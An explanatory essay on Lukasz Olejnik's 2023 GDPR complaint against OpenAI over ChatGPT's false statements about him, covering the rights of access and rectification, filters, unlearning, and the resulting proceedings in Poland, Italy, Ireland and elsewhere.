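# Lukasz Olejnik on large language models and data protection

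## Who Olejnik is and which rules his argument uses

Lukasz Olejnik is a computer scientist and independent consultant who works on security and privacy. In August 2023 he complained to UODO, Poland's data protection authority, that OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT breaks the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR is the EU law that has governed the processing of personal data since 2018. Olejnik had found false statements about himself in ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI had told him it could not correct them. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns from a vast body of text to predict the next word. Olejnik has also warned about the risk of typing private material into such systems, and has recommended models that run on the user's own machine.

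### Career and writings

Olejnik came to language models from research on web browsers. His *Biography* lists a doctorate in computer science from the French institute INRIA and a master's degree in information technology law from Edinburgh. Much of his published work examines what a web page can learn about its visitors through features built for other purposes. He showed, for instance, how to extract sensitive information from a browser through the ambient light sensor in a phone or laptop. The author index *Lukasz Olejnik* lists at least eleven of his papers from between 2009 and 2025. One, from 2021, is a large-scale analysis of a trick that makes a tracking company's server look like part of the site a person is visiting. Another, from 2020, uses the light sensor as a case study in privacy impact assessment. In 2023, he asked the Polish authority to demand this kind of document from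 OpenAI.

He has also worked on policy and technical standards. Princeton CITP's *Lukasz Olejnik* lists him as an affiliate of the university's technology policy centre from 2017 to 2019 and as an adviser at the European Parliament on the ePrivacy regulation, a proposed law on the confidentiality of communications. He advised the International Committee of the Red Cross on cyberwarfare. At the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, he served on the Technical Architecture Group and worked on a questionnaire meant to get designers to consider security and privacy early.

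His time at the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, is harder to date. In *Adviser at the European Data Protection Supervisor is not about chocolate*, Olejnik announced that he would be advising the Supervisor "starting soon". The post is undated, but in it he looks back on the year the GDPR took effect and ahead to 2019, so he probably started in late 2018 or early 2019. His biography lists the EDPS among earlier affiliations and gives no end date. His books are *Philosophy of Cybersecurity* and *Propaganda: From Disinformation and Influence to Operations and Information Warfare*.

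Olejnik has written only a complaint, a supplement to it and a few blog posts on language models and privacy. *AI, LLMs, GDPR complaint, and human dignity* is his own account of the complaint. *Online inference with LLMs is a security and privacy risk* warns about prompts, and *Playing with Model Context Protocol and local Large Language Models* describes a small anonymization tool he built around a model on his own computer. His blog has 74 posts under *Posts for "privacy"* and five under *Posts for "LLM"*, and the two groups barely overlap. By November 2026 the newest AI posts on his front page were about influence operations. He returned to privacy that year in *The European Commission is turning Google Search into a privacy and national-security risk*, which mentions AI chatbots only as possible recipients of people's search queries. His newsletter, TechLetters, may contain shorter remarks.

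The legal documents are also not entirely in Olejnik's own words. Maciej Gawronski, a lawyer at the Warsaw firm GP Partners, signed both *Complaint Against Unlawful Processing of Personal Data* (2023) and *Letter to supplement the position of Mr. Łukasz Olejnik in the complaint* (2023). Olejnik writes that the firm prepared the complaint with his direct input and took the case for free. He also says that he is neither an activist nor an NGO, and that he had never filed a GDPR complaint before.

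### The rules

The GDPR protects personal data, which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, called the data subject. Public information can also be personal data. Processing is nearly anything a computer can do with such data, from collecting it to showing it to someone. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how the data is processed, and it is responsible for that processing. Olejnik's complaint treats OpenAI as the controller for ChatGPT. The roles are harder to assign when one firm builds a product on another's model. *AI Privacy Risks and Mitigations in LLMs* (2025) covers the legal roles by type of service. It comes from the EDPB, the board in which the EU's national authorities agree common positions.

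Article 5 contains the general principles. Under Article 5(1)(a), the controller must process data lawfully, fairly and transparently. This means it must have a legal ground, such as consent or a legitimate interest, deal honestly with people, and let them find out what it does with their data. Under the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d), it must take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify data that are inaccurate, "having regard to the purposes" of the processing.

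Both phrases soften the duty. Gawronski accepts this in the complaint, citing a Polish legal commentary under which a controller need not search systematically for errors but must react when someone reports one. The words about purposes leave more room for dispute, because it is unclear how accurate a statement must be when the tool's purpose is to produce plausible conversation. A company can argue that users know they are getting predictions, while a person named in a false claim will point to the readers who take it for fact.

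Several further articles turn the principles into things a person can ask for:

- Article 14 covers data that the controller got from somewhere other than the person, as with text from the web. The controller must tell her what it has, where it came from and what it does with it, unless that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort.
- Article 15, the right of access, lets her ask. She can have confirmation that the controller processes her data, a copy of them, and particulars such as purposes, recipients and any available information on the source. In January 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the Austrian postal service, that the controller must normally name the actual recipients and may not stop at categories.
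- Article 16, the right to rectification, lets her have inaccurate data corrected "without undue delay" and incomplete data completed.
- Article 12 governs the manner of all this. Answers must be concise, intelligible and in plain language, and the controller must make the rights easy to use.

Erasure under Article 17 requires the controller to delete the data in certain conditions. Under restriction, covered by Article 18, the controller keeps the data but stops most uses, for instance while it checks a disputed fact. If a company stops its chatbot from answering questions about someone, that ends one use of her data, but the training text stays on the company's disks and what the model learned from it stays in the model. Gawronski therefore classes such a block as restriction.

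The controller has two more duties that apply whether or not anyone complains. Article 25, on data protection by design, requires it to build safeguards into a system both when choosing how to process data and while processing it. The safeguards required depend on the state of the art, the cost and the risk to people, so the duty is broad and hard to measure. Olejnik, who had worked on a design questionnaire for web standards, calls it "the very center of the GDPR". Article 35 requires a written impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. A company doesn't have to publish the assessment, so an outsider who wants to know what the designers considered has to get an authority to ask for it.

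Under Articles 56 and 60, the one-stop-shop, the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads a cross-border case, and the others cooperate with it. An office in the EU is not necessarily a main establishment. In January 2019 the French authority, CNIL, penalised Google directly, reasoning that Google's Irish entity had no power to decide the purposes and means of the processing.

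### Where a language model handles personal data

Data protection first becomes relevant to a large language model when text is collected to train it. Xabier Lareo of the EDPS writes in *Large language models (LLM)* that most of this text comes from the public web; a single release of Common Crawl, a web archive, contains more than three billion pages. The pages name public figures and many other people, sometimes wrongly. Most of those people have never dealt with the company that trains the model.

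The second is the text that a model generates about people. Privacy International's *Large language models and data protection* describes how the system predicts the word most likely to follow the text so far, using patterns in the text it was trained on. A question about a named person starts the same process, and the model generates sentences about her even if the training text contained little about her.

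The third point is the prompt, where users type in facts about themselves and others, as when a manager pastes in a complaint about an employee. This data is at least ordinary text, which a company can store, search and delete with ordinary tools. The worry is who else can read it. In his account of the data protection complaint, Olejnik mentions "input (data collection) and output (data generation)", which covers the first two points, and he discusses prompts in his warning about online models.

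### A memorized statement and an invented one

Marta Zielińska, an invented example, is a vet in Toruń. Her clinic's website, a business directory and two local newspapers mention that she opened her practice in 2011, and a company has collected those pages to train a chatbot's model. When somebody asks about her, the chatbot answers that she opened a practice in Toruń in 2011. If the model can do this because it retained the passage closely enough to reproduce it, the statement is memorized.

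The answer continues with the claim that she paid a fine in 2016 for neglecting an animal. No page anywhere contains this claim. The training text did contain many articles about vets, some of them about fines, and the claim is a likely continuation of the sentences before it. Lareo and most others call this sort of invented statement a hallucination, a word Olejnik refuses to use for what ChatGPT generated about him. The same process produced both sentences, and the reader cannot tell from the answer which one is invented.

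A statement can also be both memorized and false, as it would be if one of the newspapers had printed 2001 by mistake and the model repeated it. Gawronski separates two kinds of error in the complaint, those already in the source data and those that arise only when the model generates text. Cleaning up the sources can help with the first kind but does little for the second.

The sentence about the fine can be personal data even though it is false. The definition covers information relating to an identifiable person, whether or not it is true, and "a vet called Marta Zielińska in Toruń" identifies one woman. Article 16 also gives people a right to correct inaccurate personal data, which presupposes that inaccurate data can be personal. The argument is weaker on identifiability. If the model had produced only a common name and a crime, with no town or job, it might be impossible to say whom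 the sentence concerned.

It seems that the generated statement about Zielińska can be personal data from the moment it appears, even if nothing corresponding to it existed before. A company could object that the statement is only a string of probable words and that the company holds no record of any fine. It may well hold no such record, but the GDPR covers disclosure as well as storage, and the person who asked about Zielińska has now read that she neglected an animal.

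It is much less clear what she can achieve by using her rights. If she asks for access, the company can in principle search its training text for her name and find the four pages about 2011, but it will find nothing about the fine. If she asks for rectification, the company has no entry to change because, as Lareo explains, a model stores what it learns in billions or trillions of numerical parameters and not in a traditional database. He concludes that access, correction and deletion "may be difficult or impossible" for both accurate data and hallucinations. Difficulty does not by itself release a controller from its duties. The company might still filter the false sentence out of the model's output, and a large part of Olejnik's complaint concerns whether the law requires it to do so.

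### His reading of the draft AI law

Before ChatGPT existed, Olejnik was already worried about what can leak from a trained model. In *Technically-focused analysis of AI Regulation*, he reviewed the European Commission's proposal for what became the AI Act. The post is undated, but he treats the draft as just announced and mentions an attack that researchers disclosed within days of the announcement, so it dates from spring 2021.

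He liked much of the draft. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, would have to document the systems' design, accuracy and the origin of their training data, and assess the risks. Olejnik described this as an advanced form of the GDPR's impact assessment, less legal and more technical, and hoped it would replace "hand-waving" with actual testing. He noted that no standard yet existed for such reports and suggested model cards, short documents describing how a model performs and what it is for.

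Olejnik objected to the list of attacks that providers must guard against. The draft named data poisoning, where an attacker tampers with the training data, and adversarial examples, which are inputs that cause a model to make a mistake. It left out attacks on privacy, especially those that retrieve private data directly from a trained model. Olejnik called this data inference, though for language models the usual word is extraction. He found the omission hard to justify and suspected that the drafters had chosen fashionable keywords. They may instead have left personal data to the GDPR, which was to apply alongside the new law, but that would not explain why they omitted privacy attacks from a list of security threats. The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 supports him on this narrow point, since Article 15 includes "confidentiality attacks".

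The post reflects its time in that it does not discuss false statements about real people, the problem Olejnik found when he asked ChatGPT for his own biography. Its running example is a classifier that mistakes cats for dogs, and the privacy risk it describes is real data coming out of a model.

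## The 2023 complaint against ChatGPT

### The exchange with OpenAI

By March 2023 Olejnik had asked ChatGPT to write his biography. The answer correctly described him as a researcher on online tracking, privacy and web security. It also credited him with co-writing a 2020 paper, "What Web Browser History Tells Us About User Activity and Privacy", but Gawronski writes that both the title and the date were wrong. Another answer attributed several articles to Olejnik that he had not written. These errors did not accuse him of anything, but they mattered because people judge researchers by their publications.

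On 27 March he emailed OpenAI to ask for all the information it had about him, both as an account holder and in the "external data" it had used. He also asked the company to change the passage about the paper. He cited Articles 12, 14 and 15, and asked for the logic behind any automatic processing of his data.

OpenAI replied on 18 April that it was "unable to change the information". It explained that the most likely next word is not always the most accurate one, and said it warned users about this in the interface and in its terms of use. It said it could prevent ChatGPT from generating Olejnik's name and asked whether he wanted that.

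Gawronski describes the block differently. He says that OpenAI, in its first message, treated the request as already fulfilled by a general block on questions containing Olejnik's name. Olejnik also recalls an attempt to "comply" in this way. But the only email Gawronski quotes about the block is an offer. He gave the correspondence to UODO, so the authority can check. If OpenAI only made an offer, the claim that it restricted the data without Olejnik's asking is wrong, but the claim that it refused a correction holds either way.

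Olejnik wrote again on 19 April to ask about the categories of data, their sources and their recipients. OpenAI replied on 6 May that it "does process any personal data using automated decisions" with legal or similarly significant effects. The word "any" suggests that OpenAI left out a "not", and later in the same email it argues that the rules on such decisions do not apply. OpenAI afterwards corrected the sentence. Gawronski nonetheless treats the email as a contradiction and cites it as evidence that the company was not transparent, though an apparent typo that the company corrected is weak evidence of that. He is also inconsistent about the order of the statements. In one part of the complaint, OpenAI first affirms the automated processing and then denies it, and in another it first denies it and then affirms it.

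Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them, and Article 15 requires a controller to explain the logic of such decisions. OpenAI argued that Article 22 does not apply because a person writes every prompt, so there is "always human involvement". This reasoning is weak, because a person also fills in an online loan form, and a computer may still decide on the loan alone. OpenAI may still be right that Article 22 does not apply, since a paragraph about a researcher's papers is not normally a decision about him. Even then, this would settle only his request for the logic, and OpenAI still had to deal with the rest of Article 15.

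OpenAI's last message, on 7 June, contained more general information about its models, data sources and affiliates. When the complaint became public in August, the company did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Faces New Complaint Regarding GDPR Compliance*. OpenAI's position is therefore known mostly from emails that the complainant chose to quote.

### What the complaint alleges

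The access claim begins with a PDF that OpenAI attached to its April email. The PDF had headings for purposes, recipients, retention and sources, and instructions for getting a copy of Olejnik's account details, billing information, chat history, uploads and forum posts. All of this concerned him as a customer. Gawronski mainly objects that OpenAI left out the personal data in its training text, although it acknowledged that the text contains such data. OpenAI answered that it does not use training data to identify people or remember facts about them. Gawronski replies that OpenAI still processes the data, so Article 15 applies.

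This seems to be the strongest claim in the complaint. A company may be unable to find one person in an enormous amount of text, but then it has to tell him so. In *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026), the French authority CNIL advises a developer that still has its training data to confirm that it used the person's data and that the model may have retained them. The developer can also ask the person for the addresses of web pages that mention him, which makes the search easier.

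Olejnik ended his blog post by asking whether OpenAI could provide such data at all. Canadian regulators reported a partial answer in May 2026, after investigating the same two models that ran ChatGPT when he complained. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI gives people access to training data that it can tie directly and uniquely to them. Otherwise it tells them only whether their name appears, which it did not tell Olejnik in 2023.

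OpenAI listed only kinds of recipient, such as vendors and affiliates. Gawronski objects that it should have named each one under the Austrian postal case, C-154/21. CNIL read the judgment the same way in a draft of its guidance, *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2024), at least for people who ask for names, as Olejnik had. OpenAI then sent him a list of sub-processors, the firms that handle data on its behalf. Gawronski calls the list misleading because sub-processors are not recipients. That goes too far, because Article 4(9) counts anyone who receives the data as a recipient, "whether a third party or not", so the list was a partial answer.

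Gawronski also argues that ChatGPT's users are recipients, because anyone who asks about Olejnik may receive his personal data. He accepts that OpenAI could identify them only as a category. In his blog post, Olejnik goes further and asks who has access to his information and under what circumstances. Gawronski's position is easier to defend, since a list of everyone who had asked about Olejnik would reveal what those people had typed.

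OpenAI described its sources in a single sentence that mentioned public data, such as the internet, and third parties. Gawronski thinks OpenAI should at least have given the categories of source and named the third parties. CNIL has since relaxed its position on sources. In its 2024 draft, it told companies that scrape the web to keep the address of every page. It dropped this from the 2026 version, but companies must still document their sources and pass on what they know.

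The complaint also covers rectification. Olejnik asked for a correction, and OpenAI offered only a restriction. He argues that the failure is systemic, and later cases support him. In an Austrian complaint on behalf of its founder, Max Schrems, the privacy group noyb reported the same answer from OpenAI, according to Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI's 'hallucinations'* (2024). An EDPB taskforce also observed that OpenAI steers people from rectification to erasure when it cannot correct the output, according to Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) still does not promise correction. It promises only to consider requests in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models".

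OpenAI's defence is that it told users not to rely on the answers. Warnings may prompt a reader to check, but they don't correct the false statement. The same taskforce found them not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle, according to Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024).

Gawronski's design claim follows from the other two. He argues that OpenAI released a product with no means of correcting facts about people, and so in effect tested it on the public with real personal data. He also infers that OpenAI knew ChatGPT was incompatible with the GDPR and accepted this. The emails show only that OpenAI had no correction mechanism it was willing to use in April 2023, which leaves open what its designers had considered. Gawronski also applies a stricter standard than the law. He relies on the privacy-by-design principles of the Canadian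 expert Ann Cavoukian, which demand the maximum degree of protection, while Article 25 lets a company take cost and the state of the art into account.

The broadest claim, that OpenAI processed the data unlawfully, is the least developed. For text scraped from the web, one would expect an argument about legitimate interest, one of the legal grounds in Article 6, but Gawronski never names the ground OpenAI relied on or explains why it fails. He mentions that the Italian authority found no legal basis for the mass collection, and otherwise infers from OpenAI's conduct that it ignored the GDPR. Less seriously, he lists poor security among the violations without arguing for it, and he omits the accuracy principle, Article 5(1)(d), from his formal list of breaches even though he argues at length that OpenAI breached it.

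The evidence is weakest on gender. Olejnik asked ChatGPT for his gender, got the answer "male", and asked how it had worked this out. The explanation mentioned photos and biographical details from several sources, and Gawronski takes it as a description of what the system did. Olejnik is more careful in his blog post, where he writes only that the system seemed to detect demographic data "through unclear measures". ChatGPT generates explanations the same way it generates biographies, so a complaint about invented biographies should not rely on its explanations. A first name or a few pronouns would have been enough to produce the answer. Still, the worry that models can infer personal traits is reasonable. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, cites an experiment in which large models predicted traits such as gender, location and income from Reddit posts with up to 85% accuracy.

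### What he asked for, and why in Poland

Gawronski asked UODO to open proceedings and to order OpenAI to honour Olejnik's rights of access and rectification. He also wanted UODO to obtain OpenAI's impact assessment for ChatGPT, with its version history, to see what the company had changed and when. He did not ask for a fine or a ban. In the November 2023 supplement, Gawronski wrote that Olejnik cared more about better protection in future than about establishing past violations, and proposed a meeting between UODO, OpenAI and Olejnik.

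OpenAI had an Irish office, so the GDPR's one-stop-shop might have sent the case to the Irish regulator. Gawronski applied CNIL's reasoning about Google and argued that any national authority could act because the US company decided why and how ChatGPT processed data. Olejnik mentions timing as another reason but does not elaborate. The argument works as long as those decisions are made in the United States, but Gawronski supports that premise with little more than the fact that the US company had developed ChatGPT.

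### Filters, name blocks and unlearning

Gawronski disputed that a correction was impossible and proposed a filter that would check ChatGPT's answers against a database of corrections. If Olejnik reported the false paper, OpenAI would verify the report and store the right title and date. A program would then check each answer for claims about Olejnik's publications and replace the false one before the user saw it. Gawronski added that if OpenAI thought this unworkable, it should have consulted the authorities under Article 36, which covers high-risk processing.

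He argues that a filter is feasible because OpenAI can already block content, but correcting is much harder than blocking. A program can block a name just by finding a string of letters, but to correct a claim it has to work out which Łukasz Olejnik an answer is about and recognise the same claim in any wording or language. Somebody also has to decide who is right, or people could use the database to remove true statements. OpenAI tells applicants in *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* that it "cannot independently investigate disputed facts" and judges accuracy from the evidence they send.

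Late in 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT blocked certain names by stopping with an error whenever it was about to produce them. These included the names of the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain and of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor about whom ChatGPT had generated false statements. According to 404 Media's *Not just David Mayer*, typing either professor's name or "David Mayer" anywhere in a prompt ended the chat. Nobody knew which David Mayer the filter was for, and it affected everyone with that name. OpenAI said that a tool had flagged the name by mistake. Guido Scorza's name was also blocked. He said that he had filed a right-to-be-forgotten request, but ZME Science notes that nobody had confirmed a connection.

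These cases support Gawronski's objection to blocking as a substitute for correction. Blocking a name withholds everything true about the person along with the falsehood, and it also affects people who share the name. Willison (2024) pointed out in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* that the block affected only OpenAI's consumer apps, and developers using its programming interface could still generate the names. CNIL warns that a blacklist can also reveal who is on it. It prefers general rules that mask personal data in a system's output, but it recommends them for systems that are not meant to produce personal data, and a chatbot that people ask for biographies hardly fits that description.

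OpenAI has since moved closer to what Gawronski proposed. It told the Canadian regulators that it can now block particular details about a public figure and leave the rest, though this removes a false detail without supplying the right one. It can also respond to a correction request by nudging the model to search the web for the person and use what it finds, which depends on the search results being accurate. For a misattributed paper, a search would probably be enough, since a researcher's publications are easy to look up.

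The other remedy is machine unlearning, which changes the model itself. In the supplement, Gawronski asks whether OpenAI had considered it, along with filters and a correction module. His example of a correction module was a feature of Google's Bard chatbot that marked how far search results supported an answer. That feature flagged doubtful text but did not correct it. Olejnik concedes in his blog post that unlearning might not be available yet and asks whether anyone is working on it.

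Many researchers are working on ways to make a model forget specific text. Staufer describes the exact method, which is to retrain the model without that text, but this is too expensive for a large model. Approximate methods adjust the parameters to make the model less likely to produce the text, or locate and alter the parts that help it recall a given fact. These methods don't guarantee that the model has forgotten the information, and attackers can often recover it with further training or cleverly written prompts. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that selective forgetting is possible but that most methods sacrifice some practicality, completeness or robustness. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that removing specific personal information from its models was not currently feasible.

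Even a perfect unlearning method might not have helped Olejnik. Unlearning starts from a defined set of things to forget, and there may be no training text to include for a paper the model invented. Staufer notes that models may invent attributes when they have little information to distinguish a person by, so removing accurate text about Olejnik could lead to more false claims about him.

### Whether a corrected output is enough

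It is unclear whether OpenAI would rectify Olejnik's data under Article 16 by correcting every answer about him without changing the model's parameters. In the complaint, Gawronski presents an output filter as a way to comply, but in the supplement he describes the right as applying to data used to train language models. His objection that a name block leaves the underlying data in place applies equally to his filter.

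Part of the disagreement is about where the inaccurate data are. In a discussion paper reprinted as a sample document in *Adaptive Chunking* (2026), Hamburg's data protection commissioner argues that a language model stores no personal data, so the right to rectification can apply to a system's input and output but not to the model itself. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) adds that the right presupposes a traceable error, and that errors in generated text can rarely be traced.

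CNIL applies these rights to models that contain personal data, and regards retraining as the most effective way to correct them. Where retraining would be disproportionate, it accepts filters if the company shows that they work and that users cannot get around them. Proportionality depends partly on the harm, and CNIL's examples of harmful errors are false accusations of crime and reports that a living person has died. A misattributed paper is much less harmful. Olejnik could probably expect a working filter under this guidance, but not a retrained model.

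If ChatGPT invented the false title and it appeared only in the answers, a filter that caught it in every wording and every product seems enough to correct the error. The case for filtering is weaker when a model has memorized a falsehood from its sources, because the falsehood stays in the parameters and can come out wherever the filter is missing.

Correcting the sources may not be enough either. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) tested five models on 59 questions about EU legal texts that were first published with an error and later officially corrected. The models were not given the documents. Of the 127 answers that settled on one version, 57 (45%) gave the erroneous one. The questions concerned laws rather than people, and a model that searched the web might have done better.

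### "Hallucination" and human dignity

Olejnik writes that the false data about him "certainly cannot be described as a 'hallucination'". He does not explain why, but he probably finds the word too mild, since he goes on to describe fictitious works and the trust that users may place in them. The word also makes the falsehood sound like a lapse, although ChatGPT had predicted likely words as OpenAI designed it to. The legal case does not depend on the word, and Gawronski himself uses "hallucinations" in the supplement.

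Olejnik's blog post has human dignity in its title, but the complaint does not mention it. Gawronski raises it at the end of the supplement by quoting a resolution in which the Global Privacy Assembly, an association of more than 130 regulators, asks developers to protect dignity along with privacy. Olejnik sees data protection as one part of a broader respect for human rights, which helps to explain why he pursued an error that did him little measurable harm. A company was telling strangers false things about him, and the only remedy it offered was to stop its product from generating his name. But an appeal to dignity does not settle how accurate a chatbot must be or how much a company must spend on a correction, so UODO would have to work that out from Articles 5, 16 and 25.

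## What regulators and researchers have found since the complaint

### The Polish proceedings

On 20 September 2023, about three weeks after Olejnik complained, UODO took the unusual step of announcing that it was handling the case. Most of UODO's *The technology has to be compliant with the GDPR* (2023) repeats his allegations, but the authority's leaders also commented on them. Jan Nowak, then its president, said that UODO would ask OpenAI a number of questions. His deputy, Jakub Groszkowski, said that the allegations raised doubts about OpenAI's "systemic approach" to data protection, and UODO promised to examine those doubts with privacy by design in mind. These were not findings, since UODO had not yet heard from OpenAI, but it evidently thought the complaint raised issues beyond one misattributed paper.

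Nowak's successor, Mirosław Wróblewski, said in May 2025 that a decision was weeks away (Newman, 2025, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to face data protection decision in Poland in coming weeks*). As of December 2026 there was no known published decision or court ruling in the case, which Gawronski cites as DS.523.4800.2023. *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, March 2026) counted only one final decision in Europe on ChatGPT's launch period, an Italian one. Its author also recalls hearing, shortly after the Italian fine, that the authority in another country, which he does not name, had a decision on OpenAI ready to publish.

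UODO's own accounts of its work don't mention OpenAI either. In *Dwa lata walki o świadomość ochrony danych*, an interview with Witowski (2026), Wróblewski discussed scam adverts on Facebook and banks that kept the data of rejected customers. UODO's *Report on the activities of the President* (2026), a short summary of its work in 2025, counts 2,092 decisions. The omission is only weak evidence that nothing happened, because the summary leaves out nearly all of those decisions, and UODO could have closed the case or sent it elsewhere without announcing it.

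The one-stop-shop is probably one obstacle to a Polish decision. OpenAI incorporated its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, three days before Olejnik's first email, but Ireland's Data Protection Commission did not recognise it as the company's EU establishment until 15 February 2024. Gawronski was therefore probably right in August 2023 that the Polish authority could act. But the EDPB had said in a 2019 opinion that a pending case moves to the lead authority if a company sets up a main establishment in the EU before the final decision. Wróblewski was still promising a Polish decision fifteen months after the Irish recognition, so UODO presumably thought it could keep at least part of the case. Italy's authority took the same view of its own case but lost in court.

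### Italy's fine

The Italian authority, the Garante, acted first and went furthest. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' data, it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban on 11 April in return for changes. Within weeks, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training and introduced an age check, according to Cross-Border Data Forum.

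In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, and Garante Privacy (2024) announced that the company would also have to run a six-month information campaign. Tribunale di Roma (2026) lists the breaches. OpenAI had not reported the March incident to the Garante, had an inadequate privacy notice, had no system for checking users' ages, and had not run a campaign that the Garante had ordered earlier. It had also not shown that it had identified a legal basis for training its models before training began.

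That last finding comes closest to Olejnik's claim of unlawful processing, but it is narrower. A company may have a valid legal ground that it did not identify in time, so the Garante could find this breach without deciding that training a model on scraped text is always unlawful. The design breach concerned children's access to the service, not the correction of facts. No breach on the list concerned accuracy, rectification or the right of access, so the decision would not have settled Olejnik's main claims even if it had survived.

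On 18 March 2026 a single judge in Rome annulled the Garante's decision against OpenAI because the Garante no longer had the power to make it. The judge accepted that the Garante had properly opened its sanctions case in January 2024, but held that it should have handed the case to Ireland the following month. She did not examine OpenAI's nine other grounds of appeal, including its defence of its model training.

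The Garante had tried to divide the case by keeping the breaches it considered finished before February 2024 and sending Ireland those it considered ongoing. The judge found no legal basis for this division. She also thought it was backwards, because an authority would have to decide the nature of a breach before knowing whether it was allowed to hear the case. In support, she noted that other authorities had already sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland. She did not say whether Poland was among them.

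Christakis and Monga argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) that this leaves a gap. The judge explained why Italy lost the case but not how Ireland could gain power over conduct that had ended before OpenAI had any recognised establishment there. If Ireland cannot act either, a company could launch in Europe from abroad, wait for the investigations and then end them all by opening an office there. The judge's rule is easier to apply, because a single date determines which authority decides. But it is of little use to people affected by the launch if no authority can hear their case, and Christakis and Monga reasonably want the EU's Court of Justice to resolve the point. As of June 2026, the Garante could still appeal to Italy's supreme court, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). There is no known appeal.

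The ruling does not bind Polish courts, but OpenAI could use the same argument against a Polish decision. Even on the Garante's theory, Olejnik's case might belong in Dublin, because he asked for data and a correction, and a failure to provide them arguably continues until the company does. This also makes the gap less of a risk for him than for people whose complaints concern only the launch. He can send OpenAI's Irish company the same requests again, and if it refuses, the Irish authority clearly has the power to act.

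### What complainants have obtained in Dublin

In June 2023 somebody in the Netherlands asked OpenAI for a copy of all their personal data used to train any model, and for the names of the third parties that had supplied or received their data. They also asked whether OpenAI thought that Article 22, on automated decisions, applied. Olejnik had asked for much the same things that spring. The Dutch authority passed the person's complaint to Ireland, and the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes how it ended.

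OpenAI told the complainant that its training data is not indexed by person. It could search for a verified identifier, such as an email address, but this would not find every mention of someone. It had searched for the complainant's address and found nothing. It promised to filter the complainant's verified data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account. The complainant had called OpenAI's previous answer unsatisfactory but did not reply when the Commission asked about this one, so the Commission treated the complaint as withdrawn.

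The Commission noted that OpenAI had now provided the requested data. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's admission that its search could miss some data, since the complainant had asked for all of it. Searching by email address would be a particularly poor way to find data about Olejnik, because an article about his research may not contain it. A search for his name together with the titles of his papers would probably find more. The Commission did not have to decide whether Article 15 requires such a search, and a settlement sets no precedent, so the strongest claim in Olejnik's complaint remains untested.

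Complaints about accuracy have moved slowly. In April 2024 noyb filed its Austrian complaint on behalf of Max Schrems. It named OpenAI's American company as the controller and asked the Austrian authority not to apply the one-stop-shop, much as Gawronski had done in Poland. According to the log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian authority decided in September 2024 that it was not solely responsible for the case, and by January 2025 the case was with a complaint-handling unit in Dublin. OpenAI had meanwhile answered the access request, but noyb considered the answer incomplete. The case was still pending in late 2025.

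A second complaint concerns a far more harmful error. ChatGPT falsely said that a Norwegian man had murdered two of his children and tried to murder the third. noyb (2025) complained to Norway's authority in March 2025 that this breached the accuracy principle. The group wants OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model (train it further) so that it stops producing such errors. Ireland's authority had taken over this case too by June 2025, and noyb still listed it as pending in early 2026.

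If a regulator rules on how accurate a chatbot must be, it is more likely to do so in the Norwegian case than in Olejnik's. It is much harder for OpenAI to argue that a warning under the text box is enough when the error is a false accusation of murder. A ruling for the Norwegian would help Olejnik on the principle, but OpenAI could still argue that his misattributed paper did not justify the same effort.

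### Whether a trained model contains personal data

OpenAI's search for the Dutch complainant covered its training text, which plainly contains personal data. Olejnik's claim to a copy of what that text contains about him therefore does not depend on whether the model itself counts as containing personal data. That question matters more for correction. If the model does contain personal data, the rights of access and rectification extend to its parameters, and a company cannot meet them only by cleaning up its files and output.

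Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in July 2024 that a language model does not itself contain personal data. Before training, a program cuts text into tokens, which are often fragments of words, and converts them into numbers. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to reflect how tokens occur together across the text. In the commissioner's view, the trained model holds statistical relations between fragments, none of which singles out a person as a phone number or an IP address can. On this view, a chatbot that produces a true sentence about someone has assembled it afresh. The commissioner knew that researchers had recovered training text from models, but thought this mattered legally only if someone could do it without disproportionate effort. The GDPR would still apply to the collection of training text and to a chatbot's inputs and outputs.

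The EDPB declined to adopt this as a general rule. In Opinion 28/2024, issued that December at Ireland's request, it said that authorities must judge each model separately. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant both that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model and that someone could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. The authority must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and the developer must be able to document its claim of anonymity, for instance with the results of attacks on its own model. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads CNIL's method as requiring this analysis for every model trained on personal data, whatever the result.

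This test concerns whether a model outputs real data from its training set. A model could pass it and still invent papers by Olejnik, because an invented title was never in the training set. He could object to ChatGPT's false output, but he could not use it to show that the model contains his data.

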